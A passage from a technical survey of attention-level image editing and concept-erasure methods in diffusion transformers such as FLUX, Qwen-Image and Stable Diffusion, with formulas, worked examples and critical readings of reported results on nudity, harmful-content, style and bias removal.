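Improving both preservation and prompt match is a good result, because most controls trade one for the other. But the scores are for the whole system, and the main evidence for the head weights alone is a few pictures. When Xu and colleagues turned a tennis ball into an apple or a piece of origami without the head weights, some of the ball's texture remained.

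HeadRouter also has trouble with very familiar subjects. Adding a description to "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt may change the image little, because the name already implies specific visual details. As with Prompt-to-Prompt, a poor inversion limits how closely the result can match the photograph.

### FluxSpace

Instead of multiplying what a head already does, an editor can add something new to the attention output. Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag (2024), in *FluxSpace*, do this in FLUX.1-dev with a short description of the edit, such as "eyeglasses". They use only the blocks that keep separate weights for text and image, which are the first 19 of the model's 57. At each step, an attention layer in these blocks produces three outputs:

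- o, with the prompt for the original picture
- o_edit, with the word "eyeglasses"
- o_empty, with an empty prompt.

The output for "eyeglasses" also contains general information about the image, which the edit should leave alone. FluxSpace treats o_empty as a sample of that information and removes the part of o_edit that points in the same direction:

o_new = o + s · [o_edit − (o_edit · o_empty / |o_empty|²) · o_empty]

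Suppose o_edit is (3, 1) and o_empty is (2, 0). The part of o_edit that points in the same direction as o_empty is (3, 0). FluxSpace subtracts this part from o_edit, which leaves (0, 1), and adds s times (0, 1) to the original output, where s sets the strength of the edit. The method changes the output of whole attention layers without identifying heads that specialise in faces or accessories.

To keep the edit in the right place, FluxSpace measures how strongly each image region attends to the first token of the edit description. It rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and applies the edit only where they reach a threshold, usually 0.5. For changes to the overall look, such as a comic style, a separate control shifts the CLIP vector that summarises the whole prompt.

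Dalva and colleagues measured two edits, adding eyeglasses and adding a smile, on 60 images. They also asked 50 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each result showed the edit while keeping the person's features.

| Method | Prompt match, eyeglasses | Prompt match, smile | Similarity to source, eyeglasses | Similarity to source, smile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDITS++ | 0.3723 | 0.3634 | 0.9177 | 0.9111 | 3.04 |
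| TurboEdit | 0.3626 | 0.3692 | 0.8954 | 0.9082 | 2.75 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.2878 | 0.3618 | 0.7858 | 0.8683 | 3.34 |
| RF-Inversion | 0.3046 | 0.3438 | 0.9359 | 0.9134 | 2.91 |
| FluxSpace | 0.3180 | 0.3503 | 0.9402 | 0.9347 | 4.19 |

FluxSpace preserved the most of the source image but ranked only third and fourth on prompt match. An editor that did nothing would get a perfect similarity score, so these figures alone can't show that FluxSpace edits better. The human ratings are stronger evidence, because raters would presumably have marked down an edit that failed to add the glasses. In the paper's examples, TurboEdit added the glasses but also turned the subject into a different person.

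Dalva and colleagues used a strength of 5 for eyeglasses and 8 for a smile, and started the smile edit two steps later. Starting earlier makes a bigger change but loses more of the original, so finding settings for a new kind of edit may take some trial and error. They ran their main tests on images generated by FLUX, because RF-Inversion doesn't fully recover a photograph's starting noise and compensates with a correction.

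### Group Relative Attention Guidance

Some newer models learn to edit images during training. The user supplies a picture and an instruction, and the model puts the tokens of both into one joint-attention sequence with those of the image it is generating. Each region of the new image then divides its attention among all three. These models often make the requested change but alter too much else, or preserve the picture but fail to make the change.

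Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing*, adjust this balance through the keys. They observed that the keys in a layer cluster around a common average, which depends on the layer much more than on the image or the denoising step. For the source image's tokens, their method replaces each key k_i with

a · k_mean + b · (k_i − k_mean)

where a scales the average and b scales the token's difference from it. Setting both to 1 changes nothing. The method uses the same two factors in every head, and the code takes only about four lines.

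They illustrate the effect with one image region and three tokens. Two source tokens have logits of 1.9 and 1.2, and an instruction token has 3.4. Doubling each factor in turn gives these attention weights:

| Setting | Source token 1 | Source token 2 | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

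Raising b moves attention towards the more relevant part of the source and only slightly reduces the instruction's share, whereas raising a strengthens all the source tokens and roughly halves that share. Zhang, Niu and colleagues therefore recommend using b to control the strength.

The method was tested on PIE-Bench with Qwen-Image-Edit, the editing version of Qwen-Image. EditScore, a model trained to reflect human preferences, rated the results on how well they followed the instruction and on overall quality.

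| Setting | LPIPS from the source | Following the instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.3428 | 8.48 | 7.26 |
| b = 0.95 | 0.3508 | 8.44 | 7.20 |
| b = 1.05 | 0.3188 | 8.37 | 7.27 |
| b = 1.10 | 0.3034 | 7.96 | 6.99 |
| b = 1.15 | 0.2907 | 6.93 | 6.17 |
| a = 1.05, b = 1.05 | 0.3042 | 8.33 | 7.32 |
| Gated attention at 0.9 | 0.3094 | 8.12 | 7.40 |

As b rises, the result moves steadily closer to the source. Lowering the classifier-free guidance scale from 5 to 1 had much less effect, with LPIPS staying between 0.330 and 0.343. But b is useful mainly when raised above 1. Setting it below 1 moved the image further from the source without making it follow the instruction any better, and by 1.15 many instructions were having less effect.

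The gain in overall quality is small. The best version raises both factors, but Zhang, Niu and colleagues found that this can cause visible artefacts. A rival method that limits which tokens respond to the instruction scored higher. They object that the rival method's effect changes in jumps and that it can't strengthen an edit. Smooth control is therefore a stronger argument for their own method than image quality.

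When a model ignores the instruction, users can apply the same adjustment to the text keys instead. In FLUX.1 Kontext, this raised the instruction-following score from 6.91 to 7.42, but LPIPS also rose, from 0.306 to 0.387. Zhang, Niu and colleagues got less reliable results in three editors that adapt an ordinary text-to-image model without further training. One got worse overall, and some edits failed. The researchers attribute this to the way such editors bring in the source image, which gives the adjusted keys less influence.

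Li (2026), in *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers*, later tested the method on the same benchmark and model and reported a much larger effect. Setting b = 1.10 cut LPIPS from 0.3523 to 0.2588, or 26.5%, compared with 11.5% in the original paper. Li describes the adjustment as applying to image tokens in general rather than only those of the source, which may explain the difference. A setting of 1.10 may not have the same strength in different implementations.

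Li also scaled the value vectors' differences from their average. Changing the keys affects the output through the softmax, where a small change can shift a lot of attention. Changing the values affects the output in direct proportion, which allows finer adjustment. With b at 1.10, the best value setting lowered LPIPS by a further 1.8%. It improved eight of the benchmark's ten categories, but the 40 attribute edits ended up slightly further from their sources, at 0.1554 instead of 0.1538.

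## Removing a concept by suppressing attention to its words

A person editing a picture knows which word to change, but a company that wants to stop its image generator from producing nudity doesn't write the prompts. It has to find the risky words automatically before suppressing them. Zhang and colleagues made one image safe by cutting attention to "nude" in 68 heads of FLUX.1-dev, but they had picked out the word themselves. In *EraseAnything*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) also tried zeroing attention to a known word in FLUX, but abandoned this because it depended too much on the exact wording of the prompt.

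Zhang and colleagues therefore built a safeguard that examines every token as the model generates the image. They assume that users can only send prompts and see the resulting images, and that the company controls the running model and decides what counts as risky.

### The reference vectors

The safeguard recognises risky tokens by comparing each new token's attention head vector (AHV) with two sets of AHVs that the company stores before deployment.

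The safe set holds the average vectors for the 100 object classes. The risky set depends on what the company wants to suppress. For sexual content, it holds one vector, the average for the risky keywords in ten sexual prompts. For other harmful content, it holds four, one each for blood, horror, weapons and drugs.

The safe set requires 1,500 runs of the model, which take roughly two and a half hours on one graphics processor at FLUX's normal speed. The company needs to do these runs only once. Adding a new risk requires a few more prompts but no training.

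### Scoring and suppressing a token

For each new image, the safeguard works as follows:

1. Run the model for one denoising step and measure the AHV of every token in the prompt.
2. Start generating. In each block, measure the sensitivity of the 24 heads again and blend it with the stored values, using 20% of the new value and 80% of the old.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the token's AHV and each reference vector.
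4. For each head, subtract the highest safe similarity from the risky one, after shrinking the safe similarity in heads that respond more to the risk than to safe objects.
5. Wherever the result is positive, lower the token's logits in that head for all image regions, then apply the softmax.

In symbols, the risk score of a token in head k is

Φ_k = sim_risky − β_k · sim_safe, with β_k = 1 − max(0, s_k)

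where s_k is the head's extra sensitivity to the risky concept compared with the safe objects. If there are several risky vectors, the safeguard uses whichever gives the highest score. The new logit is the old one minus α · max(0, Φ_k). By default α is 50, and the suppression covers only the early and middle steps.

Suppose a prompt contains the word "skin", and its AHV has a similarity of 0.80 to the risky vector and 0.82 to the nearest safe one. Without the shrinking in step 4, the score would be −0.02 and the safeguard would leave the word alone. With it, the result depends on the head:

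| Head | s_k | β_k | Shrunken safe similarity | Risk score | Subtracted from the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.730 | 0.070 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.804 | −0.004 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 1 | 0.820 | −0.020 | 0 |

If a region in head A gave "skin" a weight of 0.10, that weight falls to about 0.003. Heads B and C attend to the word as before. In one of Zhang and colleagues' real examples, the safeguard identified "body" and "skin" as the risky tokens.

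An openly sexual word with similarities of 0.95 and 0.70 has a score of at least 0.25 in every head, so the safeguard subtracts at least 12.5 from all its logits and practically deletes the word. The choice of heads therefore matters mainly for ambiguous words.

### Results on sexual content

Zhang and colleagues generated images in FLUX.1-dev from 100 explicitly sexual prompts, with and without the safeguard. They ran NudeNet, a program that finds and labels body parts, on the images and counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. The risk ratio is the number of detections with the safeguard divided by the number without it.

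The safeguard's risk ratio was 45.9%. The best of the six other methods was Gao and colleagues' EraseAnything, which retrains part of the model and had a ratio of 61.3%. UCE, which recalculates some of the model's weights, came next at 66.7%, and the other four ranged from 79.3% to 94.6%. The table breaks down the main results by body part, with each entry as a percentage of all detections in the unprotected model.

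| Method | Female breasts | Buttocks | Feet | Armpits | Bellies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 40.5 | 15.3 | 0.9 | 18.0 | 25.2 | 100 |
| UCE | 24.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 66.7 |
| EraseAnything | 21.6 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 25.2 | 61.3 |
| AHV safeguard | 18.0 | 3.6 | 0 | 7.2 | 17.1 | 45.9 |

The risk ratio here evidently counts body parts, because these columns add up to the totals. The paper defines it as a count of risky images, but a single image with a visible belly and two armpits could add three to the count. The percentages are consistent with 111 detections without the safeguard and 51 with it.

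Bellies and armpits make up 43% of the original detections, and many people wouldn't consider either sexual. If only breasts and buttocks count, the safeguard leaves about 39% of the detections and EraseAnything about 48%. The difference is six detections over 100 prompts, so the safeguard's lead over EraseAnything is less certain than it appears from the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues warn that what counts as explicit depends on context, and that their ratios measure what a detector flags.

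After suppression, 45.9% of what the detector flagged is still there. The share of images that are unsafe can't be calculated from the paper, because it doesn't report how many images the 51 detections came from. Even a fairly low failure rate matters when users can try again. If 15% of images still showed nudity, someone who ran a prompt with five different seeds would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one such image, assuming the attempts are independent. A company relying on this safeguard would still need to check finished images before showing them.

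Removing nudity is also hard with methods that need more computation. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on data filtered to exclude explicit images. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran it on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A detector found exposed body parts in 417 results, about 52% of the 796 it found for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two percentages come from different models, prompts and ways of counting, so they don't show which approach works better.

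The AHV safeguard may protect less well against indirectly worded prompts. The risk ratio was 59.1% on one set of prompts that a keyword filter did little to stop, but below 45.9% on two other such sets.

### What people saw

Three annotators also rated the images from the 100 sexual prompts on a scale from 1 (no sexual content) to 5 (explicit). A 2 meant mildly suggestive content, a 3 meant partial nudity or a noticeable sexual implication, and a 4 meant clear nudity or strong sexual content.

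The average rating fell from 3.70 without protection to 2.39 with the safeguard, compared with 2.84 for EraseAnything. These ratings are better evidence than the risk ratio that the images became less sexual, because the annotators agreed closely and their ratings don't depend on whether a program counts armpits. But the safeguard's scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 1.37, so quite a few images could still show clear nudity despite an average below 3.

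The annotators also rated images from 100 harmless prompts:

| | Image quality | Similarity to the unprotected image | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 4.53 | – | 4.70 |
| EraseAnything | 4.46 | 3.11 | 4.60 |
| AHV safeguard | 4.55 | 3.52 | 4.66 |

Quality and prompt match hardly changed, but a similarity score of 3.52 out of 5 suggests people noticed differences even when the prompt was harmless.

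### Other harmful content

To test other risks, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from T2I-RiskyPrompt, a collection made for safety research, and its own image detector. Each method had to suppress blood, horror, weapons and drugs at the same time. These are the risk ratios:

| Content | AHV safeguard | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 33.4% | 75.2% |
| Horror | 52.3% | 82.4% |
| Weapons | 35.2% | 83.5% |
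| Drugs | 22.7% | 78.3% |

The safeguard's lead is much larger than for nudity. Some competing methods scored above 100%, meaning the detector flagged more content than it did with the unprotected model. But Zhang and colleagues took the prompts and keywords for their four risky vectors from the same collection as the test prompts, so the safeguard may do less well on prompts written in another style.

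Horror was the hardest concept to suppress, possibly because a frightening picture often depends on lighting and setting as well as particular objects, so there may be no single word to reduce attention to.

### Artists' styles

The style test used 20 prompts for each of five painters: Picasso, van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. In each round, the safeguard was meant to suppress one painter's style without changing the other four. The CLIP score should fall for the suppressed painter and stay high for the rest.

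| Method | CLIP, suppressed painter | CLIP, other painters | LPIPS, suppressed painter | LPIPS, other painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 26.50 | 26.50 | – | – |
| EraseAnything | 23.01 | 24.97 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| UCE | 24.83 | 26.52 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| ANT | 26.87 | 26.52 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| AHV safeguard | 23.08 | 26.01 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

EraseAnything suppressed the target style about as well but damaged the other painters' styles more, while UCE preserved them but left more of the target style. A large LPIPS alone doesn't show that a method worked. ANT, another method that retrains the model, changed the target images most, but it did so by altering their subjects and layouts, and it changed the other painters' images almost as much.

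The set-up favours the AHV safeguard in two ways. The vector for each suppressed painter came from the same 20 prompts as the test, and the vectors for the other four went into the safe set, so the safeguard had examples of exactly the styles it had to leave alone. A better test would include painters who are neither suppressed nor in the safe set, especially some who resemble the target.

### Qwen-Image

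On Qwen-Image, the safeguard reduced detections of sexual content to 38.0% of the original number, and detections of female breasts to about a quarter. This shows that the safeguard works on a second diffusion transformer, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run the rival methods on this model, so whether it beats them there is unknown.

The result is a little surprising because Li and colleagues found that in Qwen-Image the prompt's meaning reaches deeper layers through template tokens. The safeguard may work because it acts from the first block, before much of that meaning has moved into those tokens.

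### Which parts of the safeguard help

To see whether the relaxed criterion in sensitive heads helps, Zhang and colleagues switched it off by setting β_k to 1 everywhere. The figures are risk ratios for sexual content in FLUX:

| Strength | Same criterion in every head | Relaxed in sensitive heads |
|---|---|---|
| α = 30 | 77.5% | 63.1% |
| α = 300 | 56.8% | 29.7% |

Without the relaxation, even α = 300 left more of the concept than the default safeguard did at α = 50. A higher α only increases the suppression of tokens that already have a positive score, so it can't affect a word like "skin" in the example. It also damages harmless images more.

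The comparison doesn't show that the relaxation targets the right heads, because relaxing the criterion anywhere would suppress more tokens. Relaxing it by the same amount in randomly chosen heads would test this.

The repeated measurement in step 2 seems to contribute less. When the safeguard kept the AHVs from the first pass throughout, the risk ratio was 43.2%, slightly better than the 45.9% with updating, a difference of only three detections. Relying entirely on the newest measurements gave 49.5%. Zhang and colleagues keep the updating because it gave a lower FID on harmless prompts (22.16 instead of 22.29), which is a very small benefit for the repeated measurements.

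That adds 1.3 seconds per image. The preliminary pass adds another 0.9 seconds, and scoring the tokens and recalculating the softmax add about 0.3. In total, the safeguard raises the average generation time from 5.8 to 8.2 seconds on an NVIDIA A800 graphics processor, or roughly 670 extra GPU-hours per million images. CASG, a rival that corrects the latent during generation, takes 47.8 seconds per image.

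*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that corrects each attention head in proportion to how unsafe its attention appears. The safeguard also takes into account attention among image regions, such as a concentration on anatomical features, so it could act on nudity that no single word in the prompt indicates.

### Editing the weights instead

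A developer can also remove a concept by changing the model's weights before releasing it. ESD, the method that Gandikota and colleagues developed for Stable Diffusion, trains a copy of the model for 1,000 steps. When the prompt names the unwanted concept, the copy learns to predict

ε(empty) − η · [ε(concept) − ε(empty)]

where the frozen original supplies both predictions, and η sets the strength. This is classifier-free guidance in reverse. If the original predicts 0.10 at some point with an empty prompt and 0.14 with "Van Gogh", then at η = 1 the copy learns to predict 0.06. The training needs no images, only the name of the concept.

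"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" removed an artist's style by retraining only the cross-attention weights, which left other styles largely intact. For nudity, it retrained the other weights instead, because nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

UCE needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers in under a minute. Each new matrix W minimises

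Σ |W·c − W_old·c*|² + Σ |W·p − W_old·p|²

The first sum covers the text vectors c of the concepts to remove and pulls each one's output towards that of a replacement c*. For nudity, the replacement is an empty prompt. The second sum covers the concepts p that should stay the same. Removing 100 artists at once with UCE lowered the CLIP score, which measures prompt match, only slightly, from 31.32 to 30.08, but removing 500 lowered it to 21.06.

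EraseAnything trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each concept. Training alternates between suppressing the concept and preserving unrelated ones.

| Method | What changes | Preparation | Time per image in FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | the network's weights | 1,000 training steps | 5.9 s |
| UCE | key and value matrices | under a minute of calculation | 5.8 s |
| EraseAnything | an adapter of 3.57 MB per concept | 1,000 training steps | 5.9 s |
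| AHV safeguard | attention logits during generation | 1,500 safe prompts once, then a few per risk | 8.2 s |

Weight editing therefore adds almost no computation when the model runs, which matters for a service that makes millions of images. Developers can also combine it with head selection. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes one such method, LocoEdit, which edits only the layers and heads most responsible for a concept.

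The AHV safeguard is easier to adjust. A company can change α or switch the safeguard off for a particular customer, such as a publisher of medical illustrations, without changing the model. With EraseAnything, the developer can't guarantee how strong the removal will be, and Gao and colleagues found that combining ten or more adapters weakens the effect of each. An adapter is easy to remove, though, whereas undoing ESD or UCE requires a copy of the original weights.

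For a model with open weights, however, a safeguard that works during generation has a serious weakness, because anyone who runs the model can delete it. Gandikota and colleagues give this as the main reason to edit the weights instead. Further fine-tuning can bring an erased concept back, even when the new training material is unrelated to it, so their description of the removal as permanent is too strong.

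### Why older weight edits transfer poorly to joint attention

ESD and UCE were designed for Stable Diffusion, whose text vectors stay fixed. If UCE redirects the vector for "nudity" in every cross-attention layer, that one change applies at every step. FLUX's text vectors change from block to block, so an edit calculated for the original vector may not work on later versions of it.

In 38 of FLUX's 57 blocks, text and image tokens use the same projection weights, so changing them also alters how image regions attend to one another. *Z-Erase* (2026), which covers models built entirely from such blocks, reports that older fine-tuning methods needed a special framework to keep image generation from collapsing.

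The text encoder can also make it hard to choose which concepts to protect. Some erasure methods choose them by finding words close in meaning to the target, but when Gao and colleagues searched the vocabulary of FLUX's T5 encoder, the three words closest to "nude" were "lean", "deer" and "girl". Gao's team used a language model to choose unrelated concepts instead. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) kept that approach and added a limit on how much each training step may harm the concepts to be preserved.

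It is hard to say how badly the older methods do in FLUX, because the published comparisons disagree. Gao and colleagues used the same 4,703 prompts as the Stable Diffusion 2.0 test, and Zhang and colleagues used 931 prompts from that collection. The figures below are the shares of nudity detections that remained:

| Method | Gao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 84% | 51.8% |
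| UCE | 29% | 54.0% |
| EraseAnything | 33% | 71.5% |

EraseAnything does far better than ESD in the first comparison but clearly worse in the second. The different prompts and detector thresholds may explain part of this, and how each group adapted the methods probably matters too. For example, Zhang and colleagues retrained only the key projections for EraseAnything, while Gao and colleagues also retrained the query projections. The AHV safeguard left 40.9% on the 931 prompts, but its lead over EraseAnything might shrink if EraseAnything's developers ran their own method.

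In reaching 29%, UCE also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 30.87 to 24.56, while EraseAnything lowered it only to 30.24. More recent weight edits may avoid this problem. *Closed Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes an edit that takes seconds to compute. It reports that, on both Stable Diffusion and FLUX, the edit removes concepts about as well as the best existing methods, or better, and preserves other concepts better than they do.

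## Shifting the cross-attention output along a concept direction

The AHV safeguard and the rescaling of individual heads both act on the words of a prompt. A prompt such as "a mouse from Disneyland" can imply Mickey without naming him, which leaves no obvious token to turn down. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) leave the attention weights alone and change each cross-attention layer's output after its heads are combined. They look for a steering vector, the direction in which this output moves when a concept is present, and push the output the other way during generation to suppress the concept.

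### Building and subtracting a steering vector

To find the direction for Snoopy, the comic-strip dog, they generate two images from the same seed, one with the prompt "junco, with Snoopy" (a junco is a small bird) and one with just "junco". At every layer and step, they average each image's cross-attention output over all image regions, then subtract the "junco" average from the "junco, with Snoopy" average. They repeat this for 50 pairs and average the results, so that differences peculiar to one pair tend to cancel out. For concepts that involve people, they use 210 pairs. They then scale the vector to a length of 1.

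During generation, they replace the layer's output c for each region with

c_new = c − β · (c·s) · s

where s is the steering vector and β is the strength. The dot product c·s measures how much of the concept the region contains, so a region full of Snoopy changes a lot and an empty patch of sky hardly changes. With clipping, the method treats a negative dot product as zero.

Suppose the output has only two numbers and the steering vector is (1, 0), so the first number stands for Snoopy. Region A contains him and region B does not.

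| Setting | Region A | Length of A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (3, 4) | 5 | (−2, 4) |
| β = 1 | (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 4) |
| β = 2 | (−3, 4) | 5 | (2, 4) |
| β = 2 with clipping | (−3, 4) | 5 | (−2, 4) |

A strength of 1 removes the concept's part of the output exactly. A strength of 2 flips its sign, which reflects the output as if in a mirror at right angles to s. A reflection preserves length, because

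|c − 2(c·s)s|² = |c|² − 4(c·s)² + 4(c·s)² = |c|²

Gaintseva and colleagues chose β = 2 because everything unrelated to the concept then keeps both its size and its share of the total.

Clipping is meant for cases like Region B, where the output already points away from Snoopy and an unclipped reflection turns it towards him. On SANA, a diffusion transformer with separate cross-attention layers, unclipped steering became less effective at high strengths, with nudity detections rising from 9 at β = 2 to 21 at β = 4. With clipping, detections stayed at 2.

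The method multiplies the concept's part of the output by 1 − β. A strength of β = 2 therefore resembles a rescaling factor of −1, and the factor of −2 that Park and colleagues used would correspond to β = 3. In their tests, weakening heads worked only with negative factors. Steering, however, cut nudity detections on SDXL from 282 to 86 at β = 1, the equivalent of a factor of zero, and to 27 at β = 2. One likely reason for the difference is that the layer's output includes what each region takes from the start and end markers, and scaling the words does not change that part.

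The subtraction needs to be weighted by the dot product. When Gaintseva and colleagues instead subtracted a constant amount from every region, Snoopy's CLIP score fell only from 78.5 to 72.7, whereas the weighted version lowered it to 45.8. The constant subtraction also changed images of Mickey Mouse more.

Without clipping, steering with a given vector multiplies the output by a fixed matrix. If a layer uses the same vector at every step, a developer can multiply this matrix into the layer's last projection, so steering adds nothing to the running time. The edit is then part of the weights, so a user can't simply switch it off. But applying a reflection twice restores the original output, so someone who rebuilt the steering vector could largely reverse the edit.

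### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The nudity test used the same 4,703 prompts as the earlier comparison of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, 12 with steering, and 7 with steering and clipping. It found 18 with SAeUron, the next-best method, which requires training an extra network to find its directions.

More than half of the 646 detections were feet, bellies and armpits. Detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 304 to 7, so the result doesn't depend on including harmless body parts. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.34 to 31.09, and FID, used here to measure general image quality, improved from 14.04 to 13.02.

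Averaging the vectors for seven categories gives a single vector for inappropriate content in general. With this vector, the share of images that automatic classifiers flagged fell from 48.9% to 25.6%, only slightly better than the 27.0% of Receler, which requires training. The share fell from 60.2% to 20.7% for sexual content but only from 44.2% to 29.0% for hate, where some older methods did better. Hateful images have little in common visually, so a single direction may fit them poorly.

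Removing Snoopy tested how precisely the method could separate him from other characters. Each CLIP score below compares the images with the name of the character in the prompt. FID measures how much the images differ from those of the unmodified model.

| Method | Snoopy, CLIP | Mickey, CLIP | Mickey, FID | SpongeBob, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.5 | 74.7 | – | – | – | – |
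| ESD | 48.3 | 58.0 | 121.0 | 104.7 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| SPM | 60.9 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| DoCo | 49.1 | 74.4 | 31.1 | 21.6 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| CASteer, clipped | 48.5 | 70.4 | 89.6 | 81.4 | 31.8 | 37.1 |

Removing Snoopy this way left Mickey fairly recognisable by CLIP score but changed the images of him a great deal. It even changed pictures of legislators, which have nothing to do with Snoopy. DoCo, which retrains the model, removed Snoopy about as well and left the other images much closer to the originals.

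However, DoCo's precision seems to depend on the prompt naming the concept. After DoCo removed Mickey, the prompt "a mouse from Disneyland" still produced him in many of the example images, while CASteer suppressed him much more consistently. On the nudity prompts, DoCo had 906 detections, more than the unmodified model.

Human evaluation gave similar results. After each method was used to remove Snoopy, people still saw him in 3.3% of CASteer's images, 44.4% of SPM's and none of Receler's. SPM preserved Mickey best, followed by CASteer and then Receler. A separate test of removing Mickey used prompts that described him without naming him. People judged CASteer's image to contain less of him than SPM's in 84% of 185 comparisons, chose SPM's in 2%, and saw no difference in the rest.

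Seven detections out of 646, or about 1%, can't be compared with the 45.9% that Zhang and colleagues' safeguard left on FLUX.1-dev, because the prompts, models and detection thresholds all differed. The model alone makes a large difference, since clipped CASteer left about 9% of detections on SDXL with the same prompts and steering strength.

### Using the same operation against demographic bias

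Asked for "a photo of a CEO", Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a woman in only 3% of images. Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, use steering vectors for attributes such as "male" and "female" to even this out:

1. At the first denoising step, measure the highest dot product between any image region and each attribute's vector. If one exceeds a preset threshold, assume that the prompt specifies the attribute and leave the image alone.
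2. Otherwise, remove the parts of the cross-attention output that lie along any of the attribute vectors, much as CASteer does at β = 1.
3. Pick one attribute at random and add its vector, with the strength typical of prompts that name that attribute.

The reported parity gap is the distance between one gender's observed share and 50%, averaged over eight professions with 1,000 images each.

| Model | Unmodified | EquiSteer |
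|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 | 0.051 |
| SDXL | 0.381 | 0.075 |
| SANA | 0.473 | 0.097 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of women among CEOs rose to 48.3%, and the share of men among nurses rose from 0.7% to 43.2%. CLIP classified gender as either male or female.

In the ablation, adding a vector was not enough on its own. On neutral prompts, it left a gap of 0.165 from 50%, and removing the existing attribute first reduced that gap to 0.095. But removal and addition together also overrode prompts such as "a male nurse". On prompts that specified a man, the distance from 50% should have been 0.5 but was only 0.230. Including the method's first step raised it to 0.495. That step also narrowed the gap on neutral prompts from 0.095 to 0.051, which is surprising because it is supposed to have no effect on them.

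EquiSteer offers less control over regions than CASteer. It makes one decision for the whole image and adds the same vector everywhere, so it can't treat two people separately. For prompts with several subjects or a more complex composition, the gap fell only from 0.295 to 0.155 on SANA, but from 0.262 to 0.045 on SDXL.

### Steering FLUX

FLUX has no separate cross-attention output to steer, so *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text tokens after each of the 19 blocks that keep separate weights for text and image. It also adjusts the CLIP vector that summarises the prompt.

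These methods act on the state that leaves the block, because correcting only the update that the block adds would leave in place any effect the concept already had on the state entering it. Suppose one number in a text token enters a block as 5 with the concept and 3 without it, and the block adds 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. The final values are 7 and 4. Replacing the added 2 with 1 gives 6, while subtracting the full difference of 3 from 7 gives 4, the value without the concept.

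The strength of the steering in each block is

α = γ · g · p/(1 − p)

γ is a fixed base strength. The gate g is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the concept, clipped to between 0 and 0.15. The last factor, capped at 20, depends on p, the probability a simple classifier assigns to the concept being present in the block. With γ = 225, a similarity of 0.04 and p = 0.5, the strength is 9. If the similarity is zero or negative, the steering inside the blocks switches off.

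The gate does not close for every unrelated prompt, because about half of the similarities between unrelated texts are slightly positive. Across seven kinds of inappropriate content, it closed completely on 44% to 77% of ordinary captions, and the rest usually received weak steering. Without the upper limit, removing nudity could remove the whole person from the picture.

On the 4,703 prompts from the CASteer test, SHIFT reduced nudity detections from 612 to 105 in FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX distilled to work in a few steps. The best method that retrains the model left 342. In FLUX.1-dev, detections fell from 605 to 152, not far below the 173 that Gao and colleagues reported for UCE.

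Nearly all of these detections came from prompts that never mention nudity. Konovalova and colleagues searched the prompts for 133 words and phrases and found explicit references in only 72 prompts. On the other 4,631, detections in FLUX.1-dev fell from an estimated 544 to 146. They also wrote prompts for "Charlie Brown's dog", and steering reduced the images' CLIP similarity to "Snoopy" from 24.6 to 17.0. None of these prompts were optimised to get past the gate, so the tests don't show how well SHIFT would withstand a determined attacker.

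Removing Snoopy from FLUX.1-schnell also changed images of other subjects. Mickey's CLIP score fell only from 26.7 to 25.5, but the FID between the original images and those generated after the removal was 72 for Mickey and 57 for legislators.

### How much passes through what the image reads from text

SHIFT changes text tokens, so most of its effect has to reach the image when image tokens attend to them. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the effect of reinforcement learning reaches the image this way. This further training adjusts an image model to score higher on a reward such as legible lettering or human preference.

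Adding constant vectors to the output of each block in the frozen original models recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward across six image models, even though the vectors were the same for every prompt, token and seed.

They then traced the effect in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by making image tokens attend to the text keys and values that the original model would have produced, leaving everything else unchanged. The table shows how much of each improvement remained.

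| Reward | Constant vectors | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Legible lettering | 20.5% | 26.4% |
| Human preference | 10.5% | 24.5% |

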